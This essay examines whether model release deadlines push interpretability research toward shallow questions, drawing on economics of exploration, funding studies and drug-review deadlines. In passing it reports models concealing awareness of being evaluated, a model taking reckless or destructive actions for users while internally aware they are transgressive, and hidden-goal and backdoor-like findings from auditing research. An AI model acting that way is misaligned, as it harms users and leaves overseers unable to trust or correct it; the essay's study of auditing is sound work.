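# Do release deadlines steer interpretability research toward shallow questions?

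## Interpretability, model releases and what "shallow" means

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining the model's internal workings. The models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does well on its data, so no engineer writes or chooses the procedure the network ends up using. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares this to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it odd that researchers still do not understand these systems even though they can read every number in a network, repeat any computation and alter any part of it.

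Much interpretability research happens at companies that also sell models, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2026, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released more than a dozen models in a month. Some interpretability work now informs pre-launch checks, so launch dates may influence which problems researchers choose.

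### What interpretability researchers do

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in taking a network apart: splitting it into parts, working out what each part does, and testing whether that description is right. Researchers work from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text.

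A probe is a simple classifier, sometimes only a logistic regression, that detects a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe might detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. To build one, a researcher records activations while the model reads obvious test prompts and ordinary requests, then fits a classifier to tell the two apart. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reports that expert auditors already use such tools to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express in its output. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

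Steering vectors address that gap. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or remove from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can compute one from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. If removing the direction changes what the model does, the direction has a causal role, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats steering as a test of cause rather than correlation. Anthropic researchers, for example, subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

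A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many more readable components, only a few of which are active at once. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million components in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Most components are less vivid, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls many of them "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. Others are closer to what a safety team wants. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic model, lists components with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

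A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a component for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei gives this as a case where researchers can see the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

Researchers disagree about how fully interpretability should try to explain a model. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full, bottom-up understanding of how a neural network computes. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose problems that are useful for AI safety and check their progress on concrete tasks. These are often proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test. In one such task, one team trains a hidden goal into a model and a second team tries to find it.

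Two leading company teams have moved from ambitious interpretability towards pragmatic interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in 2025. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, and now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The Anthropic team's research horizon, the time a researcher has before a project must show results, has shortened.

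### Where internal analysis enters a release

A release cycle is the repeated sequence of training, testing and launching a model. Companies differ in the details, but Anthropic's documents show the main stages and the points where someone can examine the model's internals.

1. The company trains a network on a very large body of text and then trains it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Internal analysis can start here. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts.
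2. Staff get access before the public does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review that precedes this internal deployment.
3. Evaluators test the candidate model. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability, harmful requests and behaviour as an autonomous agent. The pre-release audit, an examination of a finished or nearly finished model before launch, belongs to this stage, and here interpretability researchers try to find out why a model did something worrying.
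4. The company launches the model with a system card, its report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Internal findings can reach the front page. In the June 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive.
5. Monitoring continues after launch, and incidents need investigating. Lindsey counts this forensic work among the reasons for the Anthropic team's new priorities.

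The third stage can involve audit tools such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. They reward the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

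The launch date constrains the audit most, because an explanation that arrives a week late cannot change the decision to launch. Monitoring during training has to be ready before the training run begins, and an incident investigation is also urgent, but neither depends on a launch date in the same way.

### Three measures of depth

A question is shallow if its answer explains little beyond the single model, behaviour or test it was asked about. "Shallow" can easily become an insult for research someone dislikes, so it needs to be measured in a way that a critic could repeat with the same result.

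*Share of the mechanism explained.* Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction for explanations of neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer, *s*ᵢ, match the model's activations, *x*ᵢ. Researchers seldom have an explanation complete enough for the stricter test, so they often intervene on a part of the model they think is responsible and measure how much of the behaviour changes.

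Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) offers a worked case, which the team presents as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a set of multiple-choice questions with 100% accuracy. When researchers gave the questions a harmful framing, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and steering a single component linked to refusal brought it back to 93%. That component therefore accounts for about 87% of the lost accuracy:

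(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 0.87

The figure is high, but it measures how much of the effect runs through one component, not how many of the steps before and after that component anyone has traced.

Researchers can check *carry-over to other models* by putting the same question to a model of another size, from another developer or from the next generation, and seeing whether the answer holds. A method may generalize even when a finding made with it does not, and the two are easy to confuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions grew more informative over training in three Claude models, so the method carries over. But a description of what Opus 4.6 represented during one conversation is a finding about Opus 4.6 only. Carry-over matters a great deal for work done around a launch, because a successor may replace the model within months.

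According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a good explanation compresses what researchers have observed in a way that lets them predict data they have not yet seen. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, then removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. This prediction is valuable because it could fail, whereas an explanation fitted to transcripts researchers have already read does not run that risk.

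The three measures can disagree. A steering vector from one pair of prompts may predict behaviour well while explaining almost nothing about the mechanism, and a circuit traced in full for a single sentence may not hold for any other model. Averaging the measures into one score would hide these differences. An answer that does badly on all three is shallow, but a mixed result is better reported as mixed.

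Failed projects produce no answer to measure, and counting them as shallow would make most risky research shallow by definition. It is fairer to judge them by the claim they set out to test. Depth also differs from usefulness, since a finding about one model can be enough to stop a bad launch even if it has no value a year later.

Research can serve a practical purpose without being shallow. Developers who rely on unlearning, a kind of training meant to make a model forget dangerous material, need to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap took public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material and compared individual neurons with the same neurons in the original models. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather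 than remove it, and the unlearning that generalises appears to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that switches a model's behaviour when a certain kind of input appears.

That answer identifies a mechanism and covers several families of methods. If it is right, the hidden facts should be recoverable, which a sceptic could test. Such work is use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding in response to a practical problem. However, the study used openly available models rather than a product awaiting launch, so it is evidence about practical purpose but not about deadlines.

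Research without a practical purpose can also lack depth. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah, studying an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. The example helped persuade much of the field that networks need untangling, as SAEs do, before anyone can study them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls that interpretation a mistake. If the network had stored the car signal among the dog neurons, later neurons should have read it back out, and none do. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

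The result was shallow by all three measures. Its account of the mechanism was wrong, it covered only one network, and its prediction failed. No product deadline was involved. The essay is an informal working hypothesis, and its larger claim, that researchers can study networks directly without untangling them, goes well beyond this one circuit. But the verdict on the circuit carries some weight because it comes from one of the two people who found it.

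### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim about deadlines is a counterfactual. Take an interpretability team and keep its people, models and money as they are, but remove the release date. The team would then study different problems, and a smaller share of them would be shallow. If *S* is the share of shallow questions, the claim is that

*S*(with a release date) > *S*(without one)

A release deadline might change which question a team studies without making it shallower, since the team could move from one deep question to another. Nobody can observe the same team with and without a deadline at the same time, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

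Many comparisons can't show whether release deadlines steer research toward shallow questions. Company researchers may do more applied work than university researchers, but their models and budgets also differ. Applied work may have grown as launches became more frequent, but much else changed in those years. The Anthropic team's new horizon of 6 to 18 months doesn't fit the claim neatly either, because it is long enough to span several launches at the current pace. If release dates shape that team's choices, they probably do so through its general sense of what is worth starting, and not only through a rush to finish before a particular launch.

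At least five other explanations would produce the same drift.

1. Researchers believe that powerful AI is near. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while betting that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who accepts both estimates has reason to hurry. If this belief drives the drift, researchers at universities and charities who share it should also choose shorter projects, and colleagues who expect slower progress should not.

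2. Ambitious work has disappointed. Google DeepMind gives this as one reason for its change of direction. Teams with and without launch duties should then abandon the same methods after the same bad results, and return if the results improve. Cammarata's essay sets up a test of sorts. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main job. If that holds up and company teams still stay away from ambitious work, disappointment was not the whole story.

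3. Stronger models do new things. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor from the outside. Under this explanation a topic should take off when the behaviour first appears, whatever the launch calendar, and outside researchers should take it up as soon as an open model shows it.

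4. Company researchers have access that others lack. Someone who can examine an unreleased model has good reason to study it and leave small public models to everyone else. Outsiders with equal access and no launch to serve should make similar choices.

5. Conferences and careers reward certain kinds of work. A drift with this cause should appear in university groups too, and follow submission dates and hiring more closely than product launches. Social pressure need not favour applied work, though. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the long dominance of the ambitious approach. Another argued that planning for impact itself steers people away from important science, which would happen with or without a launch date.

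New behaviour and privileged access are the hardest to separate from deadlines, because a company's researchers tend to get a new model, discover what it does and face its launch date within the same short period. A delayed launch would help to separate them, since the date moves while the model and the access stay the same. If researchers use the extra weeks to start on deeper questions, the deadline was holding them back; if they continue with the same kind of question, it probably wasn't. Similar comparisons are possible with models that a company keeps for internal use, and between colleagues in one team who work on the same model when only some of them have audit duties. These comparisons need dated records of the projects researchers considered and rejected, as well as those they published, because much of a deadline's effect on research would come before a project begins.

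## Theory on short horizons and the choice of research problems

Economists and organisation theorists studied how short horizons affect people's choice of work long before AI companies had release cycles. Their models show how a deadline could push an interpretability team towards shallow questions, and under what conditions. But the models concern contractors, teachers, managers and company laboratories, so they cannot establish what actually happens in such a team. The opposing case comes largely from the history of technology, where practical pressure has often led to deep science.

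### Who benefits from research, and when

Governments usually sort research by purpose. In a 2025 hearing charter, the House Science Committee describes basic research as seeking new knowledge with no specific application in mind, and applied research as addressing a more specific problem or need. Official statistics add a third category, development, which the Belfer Center associates mostly with engineers in industry.

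In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies left to themselves do too little basic research, because the company that pays for the research bears the whole cost while other companies can use what it learns. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) restates the argument in terms of exploration: knowledge spills over to others, and patents and similar rights protect it imperfectly, so people explore less than would be best for society. The problem is milder for a company with many lines of business. DuPont's polymer research led to nylon, which was used in textiles, cars and military hardware. DuPont operated in all three industries, so it kept more of the value than a company with a single product would have.

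Nelson's argument implies that companies would lean towards interpretability questions about single models even if they never set a release date. A general account of how neural networks compute would help every developer, whereas an explanation of one unreleased model's odd behaviour mostly helps its owner. This incentive is another rival to the deadline explanation.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, which covers search, experimentation and discovery, from exploitation, which covers refinement, efficiency and execution. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work. March gives the example of basic research compared with product development. An organisation that learns from experience gets faster and clearer evidence about the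 benefits of exploitation than about those of exploration.

Each success with a familiar method makes people better at it, which raises the chance of another success. An unfamiliar method looks increasingly worse by comparison, even if it would be better with practice. This can happen even when nobody is short-sighted. March also describes the opposite failure, in which an organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little skill at anything.

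March used a simulation to show that an organisation can learn less when its members agree quickly. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, and 50 people each hold a true belief, a false belief or no belief about every one. The organisation has its own official beliefs. In each round, people adopt official beliefs with some probability, while the official beliefs move towards the majority view among the people who know more than the official version contains. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. Over 80 runs, organisations knew more on average in the end if their members adopted the official beliefs slowly, because differing beliefs lasted long enough for the organisation to learn from them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Fast learners received most of the gain even though slow learners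 contributed most of it, so individuals have no obvious reason to learn slowly.

The simulation does not include deadlines, so applying it to release cycles requires assuming that frequent launches make a research team agree sooner on which methods work. That seems plausible where staff have to settle on one set of audit tools for each launch.

### Rewarding punctuality when quality is hard to see

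Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores worry that teachers may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on what the tests cover. Another example is closer to a release cycle, because the duty the employer can measure is finishing the work on time.

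A homeowner hires a contractor, who divides effort between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner cannot. Care includes attention to detail and helpful advice. An hour of either kind costs the contractor the same. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because work is pleasant up to a point. A job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner. The contractor's pay is

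pay = *β* + *αx*

where *β* is a fixed sum, *x* is measured punctuality and *α* is the bonus rate.

If *α* is above zero, the contractor puts every hour into punctuality, because an hour of care takes just as much effort and earns nothing, and the job is then worthless. If *α* is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer one kind of effort and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. If *α* is below zero, the penalty for punctuality only makes the contractor work less. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no reward for finishing on time, even though the homeowner cares about delay and can easily observe it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom contain completion incentives, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

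The result is so stark because its assumptions are extreme. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, which for a worker indifferent to risk reduces to

*α* = *B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ × (*C*ₘᵤ / *C*ᵤᵤ)

*B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*ᵤᵤ is how quickly additional unmeasured effort gets harder for the worker as they do more of it, and *C*ₘᵤ is how much measured effort adds to that difficulty. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, *C*ₘᵤ is positive and the bonus should shrink. If work on one makes the other easier, *C*ₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should grow.

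In a pre-release audit, it is much easier to see whether the report is ready by launch day than how much of a mechanism it explains. If a company rewards timeliness and cannot judge depth, researchers have a reason to choose questions they can finish on time. Better measures of depth would reduce the problem, as would a division of labour that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive from the same model. One worker gets strong incentives and the tasks that are easy to measure, while another gets weak incentives and the remaining tasks. An interpretability team could do this by giving audits and long projects to different people.

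The answer depends mainly on the sign of *C*ₘᵤ. Audits take hours away from long projects, but they may also give those projects tools and problems worth solving. The theory doesn't determine the sign, which could differ between two teams in the same company.

### Why discovery needs tolerance of early failure

Manso's model has two periods. In each, a person can use a known method, which succeeds with probability *p*₁, or a new one, whose chance of success *p*₂ is uncertain. At the outset the new method looks worse than the known one, but a single success would make it look better:

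E[*p*₂] < *p*₁ < E[*p*₂ | success]

E[*p*₂] is the person's estimate of *p*₂ at the start, and E[*p*₂ | success] is the estimate after the new method has worked once. To explore, the person tries the new method first, then keeps it if it succeeds or goes back to the known method if it fails.

Some invented numbers show what the horizon does. Suppose the known method works half the time, the new one seems to have a 40% chance, and a success would raise that estimate to 80%. A success is worth 1. With one period to work in, the known method is better, at 0.5 against 0.4. With two periods, the known method yields 1.00 on average, and exploring yields

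0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Over ten periods, a person who keeps whichever method looks better after the first attempt can expect 5.98, compared with 5.00 from never exploring. The three cases differ only in how much time is left to use what the first attempt revealed. Manso adds that a team should be willing to sacrifice more at the start than a person working alone, because all its members can use one member's discovery.

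The model becomes harder when the employer sees successes and failures but not which method the employee used, and when the employee can also slack. To get the employee to use the known method, the employer can pay for success. To get the employee to explore, the employer should pay nothing for success in the first period, because the known method is more likely to produce it, and reward success in the second. An employee who fails and then succeeds should therefore earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. In some cases an early failure is better evidence of exploration than two successes in a row, and it may be best for the employer to pay for early failure. That would also encourage slacking, so the employer has to combine it with a reward for later success.

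An employer who can promise pay only one period at a time can get people to use a known method just as well as any other employer can. But getting them to explore new methods costs this employer more and is sometimes impossible. A research team that has to justify its existence at every launch is in a similar position, even if nobody's salary depends on the outcome.

The effect of dismissing people after an early failure is less clear. The threat discourages slacking, which helps exploration, but it also makes the known method the safer choice, and either effect can be larger. Feedback, by contrast, is essential, because people who do not know that their first attempt failed cannot change course. Manso argues that feedback should come without punishment. Researchers can learn from an early review that an idea is not working without losing their jobs or funding.

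Giving people room to fail may be difficult in practice. Manso recounts how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the bank would not accept a team that failed too often, and executives considered raising the target to 40%. This is only one anecdote, but the target evidently did not make the team feel safe to fail.

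Manso's conclusions also depend on new methods often failing at first. If a new method can produce a spectacular early success, the best contract may reward that success. Later studies, some of them about life scientists, tested the theory.

### When practical problems lead to deep science

Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, argued in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that the government should keep funding science in peacetime. A critical account from the Cato Institute (2020) traces his reasoning to Francis Bacon's idea that pure science underpins applied science. Bush also warned in the report that under pressure for immediate results, applied research drives out pure research. If all practical advances begin in pure research, such pressure eventually leaves applied research with no new findings to build on.

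Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* rejects the "linear model", in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. They argue that most innovation begins with a design and with knowledge that people in the organisation already have. Engineers turn to new research only when they can't get what they need from that knowledge, their colleagues, the published literature or outside experts. For example, inventors built and improved the bicycle without any acceptable theory of why it stays upright. In their alternative, the "chain-linked model", science runs alongside design, testing and production, and people can turn to it when a problem arises at any stage.

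Sometimes the science needed for a practical project does not exist. While building an electric lighting system, Thomas Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuit, on which electrical engineering now depends. Ludwig Prandtl, working on the flow of air over wings, invented a method of analysis that grew into a branch of mathematics.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admits to having still half believed in 1959 that basic researchers take little interest in applications. Research on the history of the transistor, a similar case, ended that belief. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley concluded that the existing physics was wrong or incomplete, and the theoretical work that followed led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson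 still holds that patents on basic findings would slow both science and technology.

Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022), but the political argument has continued. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Atkinson (2026) called on Congress to abandon the system of investigator-led basic research that dates from Vannevar Bush.

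The political scientist Donald Stokes replaced Bush's line from basic to applied research by asking two separate questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether a practical use motivates it. The answers give four kinds of research, three of which Stokes illustrated with a famous person.

| | No practical use in view | Practical use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research, such as Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Use-inspired basic research, such as Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
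| **Does not seek fundamental understanding** | Careful study of particular things, such as the observations behind a bird guide | Pure applied research, such as Edison's work on electric light |

The top right cell is "Pasteur's Quadrant". Nelson uses the term for whole fields, including cancer research, materials science and computer science, and argues that most modern research, even at universities, is in fields defined by practical application. In two surveys Nelson cites, company research executives said which academic fields had contributed most to their success, and they mostly named fields in this quadrant.

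Stokes's table makes the claim about release deadlines more precise. A team that moves from Bohr's cell to Pasteur's becomes more practical but still seeks understanding. The worry is that deadlines push teams into Edison's cell, and a count of "applied" projects would not distinguish between the two moves. However, the table sorts research by its aim, and a project that aims for a deep answer may not reach one, as the misread car detector in InceptionV1 shows.

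Companies also have selfish reasons to pay for basic research. One is that they need their own scientists to understand and judge what others discover, according to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of Rosenberg's 1990 article. Kline and Rosenberg likewise advise companies to maintain scientific work in the areas behind their products, so that somebody notices advances elsewhere and can use them. An interpretability team that knew only its own audit tools would struggle to tell whether an outside method was any good. This gives a company a reason to employ some people who study fundamentals, but it doesn't guarantee that they can continue that work in the month before a launch.

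Kline and Rosenberg want rapid, accurate feedback, but they don't defend tight deadlines either. They argue that when theory is too weak to predict what will work, progress depends heavily on how fast people can build, test and redesign. But they also describe a "false summit" effect, in which researchers solve one problem only to find another behind it, and can't know in advance how many there will be. A detailed plan made at the start commits money and people to first ideas that often turn out to be hopelessly wrong. They think a tight timetable probably harms truly radical work. They recommend clear goals, rough schedules and budgets, few large commitments early on, and regular reports on what people have learned.

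Kline and Rosenberg, like Manso, favour early information and give reasons not to make people show success early.

### Cut-offs and checks

The word "deadline" can mean either a cut-off or a check. A cut-off is a date after which a result no longer counts. A check is a date on which someone reviews the work so far and decides whether it should continue. The two can affect the choice of project differently, as an example with invented numbers shows.

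Suppose project A takes 6 weeks and has a 70% chance of a result worth 1, while project B takes 78 weeks and has a 15% chance of a result worth 100. The expected value per week is 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12, for A and 15 / 78, or about 0.19, for B. A team with no deadline should choose B.

If only results obtained before the next release count, and the release is more than 6 but fewer than 78 weeks away, A is still worth 0.12 per week but B is worth nothing. The cut-off alone changes the choice from B to A.

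Suppose instead that the company reviews B-type projects at week 8 and stops 80% of them, all of which would have failed. Of every 100 projects, 80 end at week 8 and 20 run to the end, including all 15 that succeed. The average project now takes

(0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 78) = 22 weeks

and B is worth 15 / 22, or about 0.68 per week. A good check makes the long project more than three times as attractive as it was with no deadline at all.

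Reviewers are rarely that accurate. If they stop the same 80 failures but also nine in ten of the eventual successes, 93.5 of every 100 projects end at week 8. The average length falls to about 12.6 weeks and the expected value from 15 to 1.5, so B is worth about 0.12 per week, roughly the same as A.

| Arrangement | Expected value | Average weeks | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.7 | 6 | 0.12 |
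| Project B, no deadline | 15 | 78 | 0.19 |
| Project B, cut-off at the next release | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Project B, check stops only failures | 15 | 22 | 0.68 |
| Project B, check also stops nine in ten successes | 1.5 | 12.6 | 0.12 |

By the same arithmetic, the check remains better than no deadline until it stops about 83% of the eventual successes. The threshold is this high because each early stop frees 70 weeks for another attempt. The calculation assumes that the team has plenty of equally good ideas waiting. If B is the only idea of its kind, a check that stops nine in ten eventual successes loses nine-tenths of B's expected value, and the team spends the saved weeks on projects like A.

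In 78 weeks, a team doing A-type projects finishes 13 of them and can expect about nine successes, for an expected total of about 9. A team that spends the same time on one B-type project, with no check, has an expected total of 15 but an 85% chance of ending with nothing. A manager who judges teams by visible results will probably prefer the first team.

Whether a release date acts as a cut-off depends partly on the finding. An explanation of one model's odd behaviour loses much of its value when that model launches, but an explanation that carries over to other models is just as useful at later launches. A release date cuts off research of the second kind only if the company reserves credit or staff for work that serves the coming launch.

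If the release date serves as a check on progress, its effect depends on how well early signs predict success, and theory gives some reason to doubt that they predict it well. In Manso's model, an early failure can mean that someone tried something new. A project can also look nearly finished before most of its problems have appeared (a "false summit"). Some interpretability researchers limit exploration to two weeks, but this can work as a check only if two weeks is long enough to learn something about a project that may need eighteen months.

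## Measured effects of deadlines in other sciences

Economists and political scientists have measured how time pressure affects biologists, drug companies, drug regulators and volunteers in a laboratory. Some of their studies are about which projects people choose, and others are about how well people carry them out. Only effects on choice bear directly on *S*, the share of shallow questions a team studies. But to an outsider, poorly executed work on a deep question can look much like work on a shallow one. If a team has no time to repeat its experiment on a second model, nobody learns whether the finding carries over, and the answer to a deep question scores as shallow.

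### Longer funding and bolder projects

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them drop a failing idea for a better one. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds a project the scientist has described in advance. The grant is shorter, and a scientist with few results will struggle to renew it.

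The HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995, and the economists followed their work through 2006, according to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). They compared this group with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH money, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group before its appointment.

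HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that reached the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, papers with fewer citations than the least-cited work they had done before their appointment. More money for the same kind of research might explain the extra papers, but it would not obviously produce more hits and more flops together, as riskier projects would. The papers' keywords also show that HHMI investigators moved further from their earlier topics, which fits this explanation.

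The study uses keywords as a proxy for the choice of question and citations as a proxy for the quality of the answer. Its main weakness is that HHMI did not pick its investigators at random, and HHMI's committees may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. HHMI support also combines time, money, prestige, freedom and expert feedback, so the estimates can't isolate the effect of a longer time horizon.

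In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, asked people to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose a location, price, colour and amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit and a customer comment. In a letter, the previous manager recommended the business district and gave a recipe that worked reasonably well there. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there also had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the old profit. The experimenters varied only how they paid the players.

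| Pay | Players who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| Last 10 rounds only, but the game ends early if profits in the first 10 are too low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

The third contract applies Manso's theory by not penalizing early failure and by rewarding later success. The first three groups had 46, 51 and 47 players, so the 40-point gap between the first contract and the third has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The 20-point gap between the fixed wage and the third contract has a similar margin, so its range only just excludes zero.

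The fixed-wage players explored a lot, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept thorough notes on what they had tried, compared with 82% under the third contract. Freedom from pressure was evidently not enough to make players search well, and they searched better when they would eventually be paid for a good discovery.

The fourth contract resembles a project review that can end in cancellation. Its players still earned nothing from the first ten rounds, so they had the same reason to explore as the third group if they survived the halfway point. The threat of termination erased 35 of the 40 points that tolerant pay had gained, and compensation restored 20 of those 35. This is some of the clearest evidence that the consequences of failing a review matter, as well as its timing.

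The experiment mainly measures whether a player looks for a new location or refines the old one. Ederer and Manso assigned the contracts themselves, so the comparison does not have HHMI's selection problem. However, a session lasted about an hour, and the designers built the game so that exploration would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a better option exists, but not how often one exists in research. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have registered a new run of the three main contracts. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* lists it as ongoing, with a start date of March 2025 and an end date of April 2026.

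### Cancer trials that take too long

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) directly tests whether people avoid questions that take a long time to answer, using the large differences in length among cancer trials. To show that a drug prolongs life, a company has to wait until enough patients in the comparison group have died. That happens fairly quickly in advanced cancer, more slowly in early cancer, and slowest in prevention trials, where participants start out healthy.

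A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies generally file before their trials begin, so a 3-year trial leaves roughly 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves about 2. Companies may also care too little about distant profits, which Budish and colleagues call short-termism. In their model, either of these causes would draw private money towards quick trials.

They matched trials with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer, and found fewer trials where patients live longer. This alone proves little, because patients close to death may be more willing to try new drugs, and early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs. Two other comparisons strengthen the case. The pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, which do not depend on patents. It was also weaker for blood cancers, where regulators often accept a change in blood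 or bone marrow as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for survival data.

Budish and colleagues used the blood cancers to estimate what would have happened if companies had not faced such long waits with other cancers. They put the loss at about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. That total is much less certain than the direction of the effect, because it assumes that other cancers would have attracted research in the same way as blood cancers if quick measures had been available.

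The study measures which questions researchers chose and provides little evidence about how well they ran the trials. Its results on blood cancers are the most interesting for interpretability. Blood counts serve as a proxy for survival, and this quick measure made it possible to work on a problem whose full answer takes decades, rather than pulling researchers further towards short-term work. But the measure has to be a good one, because a drug can improve a blood count without prolonging life. Similarly, an interpretability method can succeed on a model with an artificially planted goal and fail on a real one.

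### Review deadlines and drug safety

The closest parallel to a pre-release audit is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of a new drug. In both, specialists examine a product that a company wants to sell, with a target date for finishing. The application determines which questions drug reviewers examine, so studies of drug reviews measure only the quality of the answers.

Until 1992 the FDA had no binding time limit for reviewing drugs. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency has to complete nine in ten on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve for others. The twelve-month limit fell to ten in 1997.

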